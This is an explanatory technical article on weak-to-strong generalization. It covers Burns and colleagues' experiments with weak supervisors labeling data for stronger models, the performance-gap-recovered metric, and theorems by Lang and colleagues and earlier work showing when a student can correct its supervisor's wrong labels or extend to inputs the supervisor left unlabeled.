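# When a student model can surpass the weaker supervisor that labeled its data: label correction, unlabeled inputs, and proven limits

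## What does it mean for a student to surpass its supervisor?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model trained on a source's labels becomes more accurate than the source. The source is called the supervisor (or, in many papers, the teacher), and the model is called the student. A supervisor can be a small neural network, a person working outside their expertise, or a rule that checks for a single word. Engineers have trained models on cheap, unreliable labels for years, because accurate ones are slow and expensive to collect. The subject drew wider attention in December 2023, when *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed it as a small working version of the problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

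*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) assumes that every input x, such as a film review, has one true label y(x). The supervisor either assigns x a pseudolabel ỹ(x), which may be wrong, or abstains. Inputs with a pseudolabel are covered, and the rest are uncovered. The student, a function f, trains on the covered inputs and their pseudolabels and never receives a true label. Researchers hold back true labels for scoring, usually by error rate, the share of inputs on which a prediction differs from the true label. The supervisor's mistakes are systematic rather than random. A fixed rule makes the same mistake on the same input every time, so labeling that input twice does not help.

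On this description, the student should not surpass its supervisor. Training reduces its disagreement with the pseudolabels, including the wrong ones. A student flexible enough to represent the supervisor can eliminate that disagreement by copying it, which gives the student exactly the supervisor's error rate. Burns and colleagues reasoned that, with infinite training data, plain training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70%, and finishes at 75%.

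A student might surpass its supervisor by drawing on what it learned in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining may already have given it features that separate praise from complaint, or working code from broken code, so the pseudolabels only have to indicate which features matter. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that came with the paper, describes this as eliciting latent knowledge. This idea doesn't explain much by itself, because the student could still learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task.

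### The experiment that posed the question

Burns and colleagues ran each test in three steps. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels (fine-tuning is further training on a particular task) and had it label fresh examples. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Then, for comparison, they fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. From the three accuracies they computed the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

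PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The small models described as "GPT-2-level" shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, so it is not quite right to say, as people often do, that GPT-2 supervised GPT-4.

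On 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. The smallest supervisor paired with the largest student recovered less, with a median of about 25%. That median rose to nearly 80% when the training objective included a confidence loss, a term that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the pseudolabel. OpenAI placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

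Results were weaker on chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best first move. Students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. Using a chain of intermediate models, each labeling data for the next, improved the results. Reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer, gave the poorest results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most relevant to the purpose of the experiment because developers use reward models to shape how assistants behave.

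The students did copy some of the supervisor's errors. They often agreed with the supervisor on a larger share of inputs than it got right, which would be impossible otherwise. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Capacity alone therefore does not seem to determine how much a student copies, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

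Burns and colleagues named two reasons the setup may overstate how well a student can do. Future models, trained on large amounts of human text, may find human errors easier to imitate than these students found the errors of small models. The pretraining text may also have contained the tasks in some form. In the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility on images. AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a simple classifier built on features from DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images. The student recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, so prior exposure to the tasks in pretraining text cannot fully explain the gains. But Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain training on weak labels often leaves the student worse than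 its supervisors when the data distribution shifts.

### Why it matters in late 2026

OpenAI has since reached the GPT-6 generation, so the percentages from 2023 are a poor guide to what a current student would recover. But the situation that the experiment imitated is now much closer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that machine intelligence is starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways. He adds that in one of the two main methods of alignment training, an AI usually evaluates the model's actions, and that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives proofs, plans and code as examples of output that people or weaker models may be unable to verify fully. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says that people can still read and understand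 what today's models produce, but calls supervision beyond that point an unsolved problem.

Newer experiments leave the question open. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small open models from the Qwen family and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. The best of these methods transferred well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), but gave no statistically significant improvement in one trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes earlier work in which students surpassed their supervisors but did not reach the performance that true labels would have given. Because a method can work on one pair of models and not on another, we need to know what the gain depends on, which the mathematical results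 help explain.

### Two kinds of gain

Suppose we have 1,000 film reviews, half of them favorable. The supervisor is a rule that Lang and colleagues use as an illustration. It labels a review positive if the review contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. In our example, no review contains both words and 200 contain one of them. The rule labels 160 of these correctly and 40 incorrectly, perhaps including one that calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours". The other 800 reviews have no label.

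Two students now train on the 200 pseudolabels. One reproduces the rule exactly and guesses on inputs the rule doesn't cover, while the other does better. The counts are invented for illustration.

| | Rule | Student that copies | Student that improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered reviews, right | 160 | 160 | 180 |
| Covered reviews, wrong | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Uncovered reviews, right | – | about 400 | 640 |
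| Uncovered reviews, wrong | – | about 400 | 160 |
| Reviews without a label | 800 | 0 | 0 |

On the covered reviews, the better student has an error rate of 10%, against 20% for the pseudolabels it trained on. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. On the uncovered reviews, its error rate is 20%, against 50% for guessing, which they call coverage expansion. The two need to be measured separately because the rule abstains on the 800 uncovered reviews and so has no error rate there. Comparing total mistakes would be misleading, since the better student makes 180 and the rule makes only 40. In the main tests by Burns and colleagues, the supervisors labeled every example, so those results concern only correction. On real reviews, Lang and colleagues measured correction for one of the two labels but not for the other.

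### What might keep a student from copying

A student that copies its supervisor is a realistic case. Lang and colleagues describe a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and labels a review by the sign of the total. It reproduces the rule perfectly if it gives "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one, and every other word zero. The rule is therefore in the student's hypothesis class, the set of all functions that training could select. They compare this student with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. That second student could not fit the rule's labels exactly.

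Training can also favor a different solution when the student is able to copy its supervisor. Regularization adds a penalty for some kinds of solution, and the common L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose "superb" occurs in every review that contains "incredible". A weight of 1 on "incredible" gives a penalty of 1. A weight of 1/2 on each word gives those reviews the same total score, but the penalty is only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The penalty therefore favors splitting the weight between the two words, and the student will then give a positive score to an uncovered review that contains "superb" but not "incredible".

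Early stopping ends training before the student fully fits the pseudolabels. It helps if the student learns the general pattern before it learns the particular mistakes in the labels. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the performance of some students did peak and then decline within a single pass through the data.

An overparameterized model has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so it can usually fit every label exactly, right or wrong. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, such a student can approach perfect accuracy even when the pseudolabels are barely better than coin flips. The result is surprising because an overparameterized student would seem the most likely to copy its supervisor, and this one can represent its supervisor fully.

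*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) points out that most theoretical explanations give the student a richer hypothesis class, stronger regularization or an earlier stop than the supervisor. In the paper's own linear model, supervisor and student share one hypothesis class and one training rule, and both train to the end. The student still surpasses the supervisor when the number of pseudolabeled inputs is intermediate. It learns too little of the target if there are too few inputs and inherits the supervisor's errors if there are too many. So none of the three advantages is necessary, though any of them may contribute in a real model.

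### The basic inequality

Write err(f, y) for the student's true error rate on the covered inputs, err(f, ỹ) for its rate of disagreement with the supervisor, and err(ỹ, y) for the supervisor's own error rate. Then

err(f, y) ≤ err(f, ỹ) + err(ỹ, y).

The proof takes one step. If the student is wrong on an input, it either disagrees with the pseudolabel or agrees with a wrong one. Lang and colleagues call the result the trivial bound, and it holds for any student and supervisor.

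The inequality is also too weak to show a gain. Suppose the improved student in the film example corrected 25 of the 40 wrong labels and spoiled 5 of the 160 right ones, which leaves the 20 errors in the table. It disagrees with the rule on 30 of 200 reviews, or 15%. The inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 15% + 20% = 35%, although the student's actual error rate is 10%. Even if the student fit the pseudolabels perfectly, the bound would still be 20%, the supervisor's own error rate.

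The bound is loose because it ignores which pseudolabels the student disagrees with. With two possible labels, every disagreement either corrects a wrong pseudolabel or spoils a right one. If all 30 disagreements had fallen on wrong labels, 10 errors would remain and the student's error rate would be 5%. If all 30 had fallen on right labels, there would be 70 errors and the rate would be the full 35%. The student's disagreement and the supervisor's error are the same in both cases, so any bound that uses only those two numbers must allow for both. A proof of improvement also needs a reason why the student disagrees with its supervisor mainly where the supervisor is wrong.

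The same difficulty arises when the labels are numbers, such as ratings. Researchers then use squared loss, the square of the gap between prediction and true value, averaged over the inputs. The inequality holds for the square roots of these averages, but it is no more informative. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ in whether the student's hypothesis class can represent the largest component of the supervisor's error. When it can, the student inherits that component; otherwise training filters it out.

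## Why could earlier theory not explain the gain?

To prove that a student surpasses its supervisor, one has to explain why the two disagree mainly where the supervisor is wrong. The older theory of noisy labels does have an explanation, which is that the errors are random. In its simplest model, each true label flips with probability α, whatever the input. A student with true error rate e then disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

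α(1 − e) + (1 − α)e = α + (1 − 2α)e.

The first term on the left comes from inputs where the student is right and the label flipped, and the second from inputs where the student is wrong and the label did not flip. If α is 0.2, a perfect student disagrees with 20% of the labels, and every other student disagrees with more. The flips don't depend on the input, so no student can learn to reproduce them. With enough data, the student that fits the noisy labels best is also the most accurate.

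The rule in the film example reverses this ranking, because a perfect student disagrees with 20% of the rule's labels while a student that copies the rule disagrees with none.

More flexible noise models don't help much. Class-conditional noise lets the flip probability depend on the true label, but the flips are still random. Instance-dependent noise lets the probability depend on the input as well, so it can formally describe a fixed rule by setting the probability to 1 where the rule is wrong and 0 everywhere else. Lang and colleagues doubt that this is an appropriate use of the model, since no random process remains. Random noise was harmless because the true label was still the more likely one on every input, and that is no longer true here.

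### A bound that ignores the student

Engineers who label data with rules usually write several, and the rules conflict. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to estimate each rule's accuracy without true labels. If two rules' errors are independent given the true label, how often the rules agree depends only on the product of their accuracies (on a suitable scale). Three rules give three such products, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. A "label model" then uses these accuracies to turn the rules' votes on each input into label probabilities, and the student trains on those.

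The theorem bounds how far the student's loss exceeds the lowest loss its class of models can reach. Two terms in the bound shrink as the data grow, at the same rate as in training on true labels. A third term, which does not shrink, measures the gap between the true label's probabilities given the whole input and the label model's probabilities given only the votes.

Lang and colleagues worked out this gap for the film rule, using a slightly tighter step from the same proof. They assume two equally common classes, with the same coverage and the same error rate α in each. Even a perfect label model can know only that the rule is right with probability 1 − α when it votes, whereas the full text determines the label with certainty. Adding up the difference in probability over both labels gives

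- 2α on an input that the rule labels correctly,
- 2(1 − α) on an input that it labels wrongly,
- 1 on an input where it abstains, because the label model can only put 1/2 on each label.

The average over covered inputs is (1 − α)·2α + α·2(1 − α) = 4α(1 − α), so the bound becomes

err(f, y) ≤ P(covered) · 4α(1 − α) + P(uncovered).

For α = 0.2, the covered part of the bound is 0.64, more than three times the rule's error rate. This part exceeds α whenever α is below 3/4, so the bound can never show pseudolabel correction for a supervisor that is better than chance. The bound also counts every uncovered input as an error, although guessing would get half of them right. In the film example, the bound is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 = 0.928, or 928 mistakes in 1,000 reviews. The better student made 180 mistakes, and the copying student made about 440.

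The calculation uses no information about the student, so it gives the same result for these two. Yet Fu and colleagues reported that the trained student outperformed the label model in four of their seven tasks. To find commercials in television news, for example, their rules relied on simple visual cues such as black frames. The student, a deep network, picked up subtler features, and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 92.3, against 88.4 for the label model. Their explanation is that the student can use features the rules don't have. That seems right to me, but nothing in the theorem corresponds to it.

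### Two independent views

An older line of work did include this ingredient in its assumptions. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) studied inputs with two parts, or views. In their example, the task is to recognize the home pages of university faculty, where one view is the text of the page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. They assumed that either view alone is enough to determine the label, and that the views are independent given the label. Independence here means that among faculty pages, and likewise among other pages, the wording of the links carries no information about the wording of the page.

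Suppose a crude predictor marks a page as a faculty page if a link to it contains "my advisor", and a student learns from these labels using the page text alone. The predictor's errors are a fixed function of the links, but within each class they can't be predicted from the page text, so the student can't tell them from random label flips. Blum and Mitchell proved that if a class of functions can be learned from randomly flipped labels, unlabeled examples are enough to raise any weakly useful predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy.

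In the form that Lang and colleagues give the result, a supervisor with error rate α on the covered inputs of a class guarantees that

err(f, y) ≤ (err(f, ỹ) − α) / (1 − 2α).

This is the random-noise formula solved for the student's error. With α = 0.2 and 26% disagreement, the student's error rate is at most 10%. The same bound holds on uncovered inputs, because whether the supervisor abstains also depends only on the view that the student doesn't receive.

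Independence is a strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell thought it somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write a page and the links to it, but added that their theorem might be a reason to doubt it. For language models, there is more direct evidence against independence. The formula implies that a student always disagrees with its supervisor on at least a share α of the inputs, but the students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, which read the same text as their supervisors, often disagreed on a smaller share.

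### Expansion in place of independence

In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, kept the two views but dropped independence. Their training runs in rounds. Each view has a classifier that is confident about some positive examples and has no opinion on the rest. In every round, both classifiers learn from all the examples on which at least one of them was confident. This makes progress only if there are examples where one classifier is confident and the other is not. The expansion condition guarantees a supply of them. For any two sets of confident predictions, among positive examples,

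P(exactly one confident) ≥ ε · min{P(both confident), P(neither confident)}.

If ε is 0.1 and both classifiers are confident on 30% of the positive examples, exactly one must be confident on at least another 3%. Balcan and colleagues proved that training then reaches any target error τ with high probability. If the initial confident sets cover a share ρ of the examples, training takes on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/τ) + 1/(ερ) rounds.

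Independence is a far stronger assumption than expansion. Under independence, even a tiny confident set in one view reaches nearly all of the other view in a single round. Expansion also allows data that fall into many clusters, where each positive cluster in one view connects to only three in the other, so labels spread from cluster to cluster over many rounds.

The theorem requires classifiers that are never confident and wrong. This leaves no wrong pseudolabels to correct, so the result applies only to coverage expansion. Balcan and colleagues also gave a rough analysis of the case where the two views disagree on a small share of examples. At first, coverage grows exponentially while the purity of the confident set falls only linearly. Once coverage nears its maximum, purity can fall quickly.

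### Self-training with wrong pseudolabels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2020) allowed the pseudolabels to be wrong and needed only one view, using neighbors in place of the second. Each input has a set of slightly altered versions, such as crops of an image with small changes to the pixels, and two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap.

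The theorem depends on two assumptions about the data. The supervisor's highest error rate in any class, ā, must be below 1/3.

- Expansion: within each class, every set V with probability at most ā has a neighborhood N(V) with P(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1}, for some c above 3. The bound uses the smaller of this c and 1/ā.
- Separation: the true label differs between an input and one of its altered versions for less than a share μ of inputs.

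The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: its disagreement with the pseudolabels, and the share of inputs for which some altered version gets a different prediction. Its error then satisfies

err(f, y) ≤ [2/(c − 1)] · err(ỹ, y) + [2c/(c − 1)] · μ.

At c = 3 the first coefficient is 1, so the bound is no lower than the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor's error rate is 20% in every class, c can be at most 5, which gives a bound of 10% + 2.5μ. If μ is negligible, the student makes at most half as many errors as the supervisor.

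A simple case shows where the 10% comes from. Suppose there are two labels, c = 5, and the supervisor mislabels 20% of inputs. The student is perfectly consistent across neighbors and disagrees with 20% of the pseudolabels, as a perfect student would. If student and supervisor were both wrong on a set V containing 6% of inputs, the neighborhood of V would contain at least 30% of inputs. At most 20% of inputs have wrong pseudolabels, so at least 10% would be neighbors with correct ones. Because the student is consistent, it would be wrong on all of these and disagree with the supervisor there. It would also disagree on the 14% of inputs where it corrected a wrong label. The total disagreement would be at least 24%, which contradicts the assumed 20%. The same calculation rules out any V above 5%. The student therefore corrects wrong labels on at least 15% of inputs, which leaves at most 5%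 where it can disagree with a correct label. Its total error is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

This proof does establish pseudolabel correction, but it doesn't allow for a supervisor that abstains. Lang and colleagues adapted it by treating each abstention as a wrong pseudolabel. Since fewer than a third of the pseudolabels in each class may be wrong, the supervisor must then cover more than two thirds of the inputs. Wrong labels on covered inputs count toward the same limit, so if 20% of them are wrong, coverage has to exceed 83%, while the film rule covers only 20%. Lang and colleagues also object that the weights in the student's objective depend on c, so one would have to know the expansion of the data before training.

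### Spreading labels to new subpopulations

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, go further on inputs where the supervisor doesn't help. They divide the data into a source, where the supervisor's labels are informative, and a target, where they may be entirely wrong. The source and target correspond roughly to covered and uncovered inputs. Each group in the source has a partner in the target with the same true label. In one of their examples, the source contains poodles eating dog food, the target contains Labradors eating meat, and the true label for both is "dog".

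The earlier theory assumes expansion within each source group and its target partner taken together, with any factor c above 1, so that labels can spread from one to the other. In every source group, the supervisor must choose the true label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. No target group may be more than r times as common in the target as its partner is in the source.

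Wei and colleagues let the student trade consistency against fit. Cai and colleagues instead impose consistency as a strict limit: the share of inputs with an inconsistent altered version may not exceed μ, across source and target together. Among the students within that limit, they take the one that agrees best with the supervisor on the source, and they do not analyze how training would find it. Its error on the target is at most

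max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ.

The supervisor's error rate affects the bound only through the margin γ, and the bound goes to zero as μ does. A student that is almost perfectly consistent has to give nearly every input in a group the same label, in all but a few groups. The label that agrees best with the supervisor is the one the supervisor gives most often in that group, which is the correct one.

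However, the constants in the bound are large. With two labels and a supervisor that is right on 80% of each source group, γ is 0.6. If r is 1, the bound is at least 40μ. An inconsistency limit of 0.1% can give a useful error bound of 4%, but a limit of 1% gives at least 40%, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Low coverage and imperfect consistency

Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which students improve on supervisors that cover few inputs. The theorem of Wei and colleagues cannot explain this. The theorem of Cai and colleagues sets no minimum coverage, but it requires the student to be consistent on both the source and the target. A student that trains only on covered inputs is not constrained to be consistent on uncovered ones.

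Both theorems require more consistency than real students seem to need. They count an input as inconsistent if even one altered version gets a different prediction. If a student gives a review and 999 of its 1,000 paraphrases the same label, the review still counts as inconsistent. If every review has one paraphrase that gets a different label, the student's inconsistency is 100% and neither theorem gives a useful guarantee. Co-training avoids this problem only because the student never sees the view that changes. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments improved without any training against worst-case alterations, and such training appears to add little to either kind of gain. The newer expansion theorem by Lang and colleagues sets no minimum coverage, and requires only that the student give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors.

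## How can correct labels override wrong ones?

Suppose the film rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" positive and correctly labels the paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. A student that gives both reviews the same label must differ from the rule on one of them, so training on just these two doesn't favor the correct label. But if the mislabeled review has ten correctly labeled paraphrases and the student gives all eleven reviews the same label, training favors negative, because that differs from the rule on one review instead of ten.

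Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about pseudolabel correction. It requires that enough wrongly labeled inputs have correctly labeled neighbors, and that the student gives neighbors the same label. The theorem treats each true class separately, so err(f, y), err(f, ỹ) and the supervisor's error rate α are all rates among the covered inputs of a single class, such as the unfavorable reviews that contain one of the rule's two words. It also requires α to be below 1/2.

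### Neighborhoods and expansion

A neighborhood function assigns each input x a set N(x) of neighbors, which are inputs treated as similar to x. The function only has to be symmetric, meaning that if x′ is a neighbor of x, then x is a neighbor of x′. For text, N(x) could be the fluent paraphrases of x, or all texts within some distance of x in a model's numerical representation. The neighborhood N(U) of a set U contains every neighbor of every input in U.

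Let G be the correctly labeled inputs of the class and B the wrongly labeled ones. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion from G to B if every subset U of G that makes up more than a share q of G has

P(N(U) | B) > c · P(U | G).

The left side is the share of wrongly labeled inputs that have at least one neighbor in U. If c is 0.9 and U is any half of the correctly labeled reviews, more than 45% of the wrongly labeled reviews must have a neighbor in U. The condition doesn't apply to sets smaller than q. Here c is at most 1 because the inequality compares shares of different sets. In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, c compares the size of a set with the size of its own neighborhood and must exceed 3.

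Expansion depends on which inputs the supervisor mislabels, as well as how many. If a rule mislabels scattered reviews but labels their paraphrases correctly, c can be high. If it mislabels all sarcastic reviews and all their paraphrases, c is 0 because the mislabeled reviews have only mislabeled neighbors.

Lang and colleagues require expansion only of the sets that the student's hypothesis class can generate. Each function f in the class generates the set of correctly labeled inputs where f predicts the true label and is robust. A function is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbors the same label. Requiring every subset of the correctly labeled inputs to expand would be too strict. Suppose half of the correctly labeled reviews have no wrongly labeled neighbor. That set violates the stricter condition, but it does no harm if no function in the class generates it.

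### Counting the corrected labels

Suppose the supervisor labels 80 of 100 covered reviews of one class correctly and 20 wrongly, so α = 0.2. The student is robust at all 100. It predicts the true label on a share g of the 80 correctly labeled reviews and a share b of the 20 wrongly labeled ones.

As long as g is above q, expansion applies to the correctly labeled reviews that the student gets right. They have neighbors among more than a share c·g of the wrongly labeled reviews. The student gives those neighbors the same label, and since all 100 reviews belong to one class, that label is true for them as well. Hence

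b > c · g.

If a robust student reproduces a wrong label, it is also wrong on every correctly labeled neighbor of that review. So if it is right on most of the correctly labeled reviews, it must also be right on many that the supervisor got wrong.

The rest is bookkeeping. With two possible labels, the student disagrees with the supervisor where it spoils a right label or corrects a wrong one:

err(f, ỹ) = (1 − α)(1 − g) + αb.

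It is wrong where it spoils a right label or keeps a wrong one:

err(f, y) = (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − b).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

err(f, y) = err(f, ỹ) + α(1 − 2b).

With more than two labels, the equals sign becomes ≤. If the student corrects no wrong labels, b is 0 and the right side is err(f, ỹ) + α, as in the basic inequality. The right side decreases as b increases.

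A lower limit on b therefore bounds the student's error, and b > c·g provides one if g is not too small. Suppose c = 0.9 and g = 3/4. The student spoils 20 right labels and corrects at least 0.9 × 3/4 × 20 = 13.5 wrong ones, so it disagrees with the supervisor on at least 33.5 of the 100 reviews. A smaller g would raise this minimum, because each additional spoiled label adds one disagreement and reduces the required corrections by less than a quarter of one. A student that disagrees on at most 33.5% of the reviews must therefore have g of at least 3/4 and b of at least 0.675.

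### The theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues generalizes this argument and allows the student to be non-robust on some inputs. It has two conditions.

- The sets generated by the hypothesis class satisfy (c, q)-expansion from G to B, for some q below (3/4)(1 − 2α).
- The share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel, or is not robust, is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

Then

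err(f, y) ≤ err(f, ỹ) + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] · P(f is not robust).

The first term is the student's disagreement with its supervisor, which training tries to reduce. The second term replaces the α in the basic inequality. Expansion makes this term smaller than α, and it becomes negative once c exceeds 2/3. The third term is proportional to the share of inputs that the student classifies differently from at least one neighbor. At α = 0.2 its coefficient is 2/3, so every 3% of such inputs adds 2 percentage points to the bound. If c is 0 and the student is fully robust, the bound reduces to the basic inequality.

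The second condition ensures that a fully robust student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled inputs. Lang and colleagues chose three quarters because their trained students met the resulting condition. The limit on q ensures that the set of inputs the student gets right is large enough for expansion to apply to it. (One line in this part of the published proof multiplies by 1 − α where it should divide, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

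For α = 0.2 and c = 0.9, q must be below 0.45, and disagreement and non-robustness together may affect at most 33.5% of the inputs. A fully robust student that disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of inputs meets this condition, and its error is at most

0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) + 0 = 0.13.

The bound on the student's error is below the supervisor's error rate of 20%, so it proves pseudolabel correction. The basic inequality would have allowed an error of 40%. The bound stays below 20% as long as the student fails to be robust on less than 10.5% of inputs.

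### A robust student cannot copy its supervisor

The theorem gives an upper limit on the student's error. The basic inequality also gives a lower limit, with the roles changed around. Wherever the supervisor is wrong, the student either disagrees with it or is wrong too, so

α ≤ err(f, ỹ) + err(f, y).

For a fully robust student, substituting the theorem's bound for err(f, y) gives

α ≤ 2 · err(f, ỹ) + α(1 − 3c/2),

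and therefore

err(f, ỹ) ≥ 3cα/4.

With α = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the student must disagree with its supervisor on at least 13.5% of covered inputs. This minimum also holds for a fully robust student that fails the theorem's second condition, because such a student must disagree on more than (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of inputs, which is a larger share. So under the expansion condition, no fully robust student in the hypothesis class can copy all of its supervisor's labels. More data or longer training will not change that unless the student loses its robustness.

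A student that copies the supervisor never disagrees with it, so in this example the bound on the student's error would be −0.07 plus two thirds of its non-robust share. If that share were within the permitted 33.5%, the bound would be at most about 0.15, but the student's actual error is 0.2. A student can therefore copy this supervisor only by treating some neighbor differently at more than a third of the covered inputs.

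In the conference version of their paper, Lang and colleagues added a stronger statement, Proposition 4.1, which says that the expansion condition fails if the hypothesis class contains a function that matches the supervisor on every covered input. The proof uses the set of correctly labeled inputs where this function is robust. This set does not expand because none of its inputs can have a wrongly labeled neighbor, since the function would give that neighbor a different label.

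However, the proof doesn't account for the exemption of sets smaller than q. If every correctly labeled review has at least one wrongly labeled neighbor, the copying function is robust at none of them. The set of correctly labeled reviews where it is robust is then empty, so the condition doesn't apply to that set. A class can therefore contain a copying function and still satisfy expansion. The theorem still holds, because such a function violates the second condition by being non-robust on too many inputs. Large neural networks can usually represent their supervisor's mistakes, so the theorem can apply to them only if training selects a robust function over one that copies.

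The hypothesis class affects the bound in two opposing ways. A richer class generates more sets that have to expand, which can lower c. It may also contain functions that fit the pseudolabels better, which lowers err(f, ỹ). Lang and colleagues point to experiments in which a richer student did better on some problems and a more restricted one did better on others, and their bound is compatible with both outcomes.

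### A tighter bound

The student in the worked example disagrees with its supervisor on exactly 20% of inputs, as a perfect student would, but the theorem only limits its error to 13%. Even as c approaches 1, the limit for a perfect student falls only to 10%, half of the supervisor's error rate. The limits are this high because the choice of three quarters allows for a student that has replaced a quarter of the right labels with wrong ones, although such a student would disagree with its supervisor far more often.

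Theorem B.1, in the appendix to the paper, works out from the actual disagreement how many right labels the student can have spoiled. It replaces c by c′ = c/(1 − α + cα) and gives

err(f, y) ≤ [err(f, ỹ) − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′α · P(f is not robust)] / (1 − 2c′α).

Its condition is also looser because disagreement and non-robustness together may affect up to 1 − q − α of the inputs. In the example, c′ is about 0.918. The table compares the bounds for fully robust students when α = 0.2 and c = 0.9.

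| Student's disagreement with supervisor | Basic inequality | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem B.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 38% | 11% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 45% | 18% | 13.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 23% | 21.0% |

For 20% disagreement, the limit is now 5.2%. A student that corrects 18 of the 20 wrong labels and spoils 2 of the 80 right ones makes 4 errors, but it also disagrees with the labels on 20 reviews and satisfies b > 0.9g. The bound uses only the disagreement, α and c, so it can't distinguish this student from a perfect one. The limit is 5.2% rather than 4% because the formula allows fractions of a review. As c approaches 1, the bound for a perfect student goes to zero.

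Combining Theorem B.1 with the lower limit on the student's error raises the minimum disagreement from 3cα/4 to cα, which is 18% in the example. A student at that minimum keeps every right label and corrects 90% of the wrong ones. Fitting the pseudolabels more closely reduces the bound until disagreement reaches this minimum, and a robust student cannot fit them any more closely. At 30% disagreement, neither theorem guarantees an improvement, because the student may have changed too many right labels to wrong ones.

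When c is 1 and the student is fully robust, the formula becomes the co-training bound for independent views. Lang and colleagues recover that setting by calling two inputs neighbors when they share the part that the student uses. For example, two faculty pages with the same text but different incoming links are neighbors. A student that uses only the text automatically gives them the same label, so it is fully robust, and the independence of the views provides the expansion.

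The self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues uses the same pairs of neighbors in the opposite direction. It requires wrongly labeled inputs on which the student is also wrong to have many correctly labeled neighbors. As restated by Lang and colleagues for comparison with their own theorem, it requires c, now measured from B to G, to exceed α/(1 − α), and it applies only to students that fit the pseudolabels closely. With α = 0.2, q = 0.1 and a B-to-G expansion of 0.5, it applies only if disagreement and non-robustness together affect at most 22% of inputs. A fully robust student with 20% disagreement has an error of at most 4%, but one with 25% disagreement gets no guarantee. The theorem of Lang and colleagues bounds the second student's error at 13.1% if G-to-B expansion is 0.9. Non-robust inputs also raise their error bound less when α is below 1/3.

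### Consistency with most neighbors

Full robustness is as demanding as the worst-case consistency in the earlier theorems. Lang and colleagues relax it by defining r(f, x) as the probability that a student f labels a random neighbor of x differently from x. The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) is at most η, and full robustness is the case η = 0. For example, a student that labels one in a thousand paraphrases of a review differently from the review itself is 0.1%-robust at that review, but not fully robust.

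A student's average consistency limits how often it can fail this test. Suppose the student labels a random covered input and a random neighbor of it differently with probability at most γ. By Markov's inequality, it then fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of covered inputs. If the labels differ 1% of the time and η is 10%, that fraction is at most 10%. Even so, every input may have some neighbor that the student labels differently.

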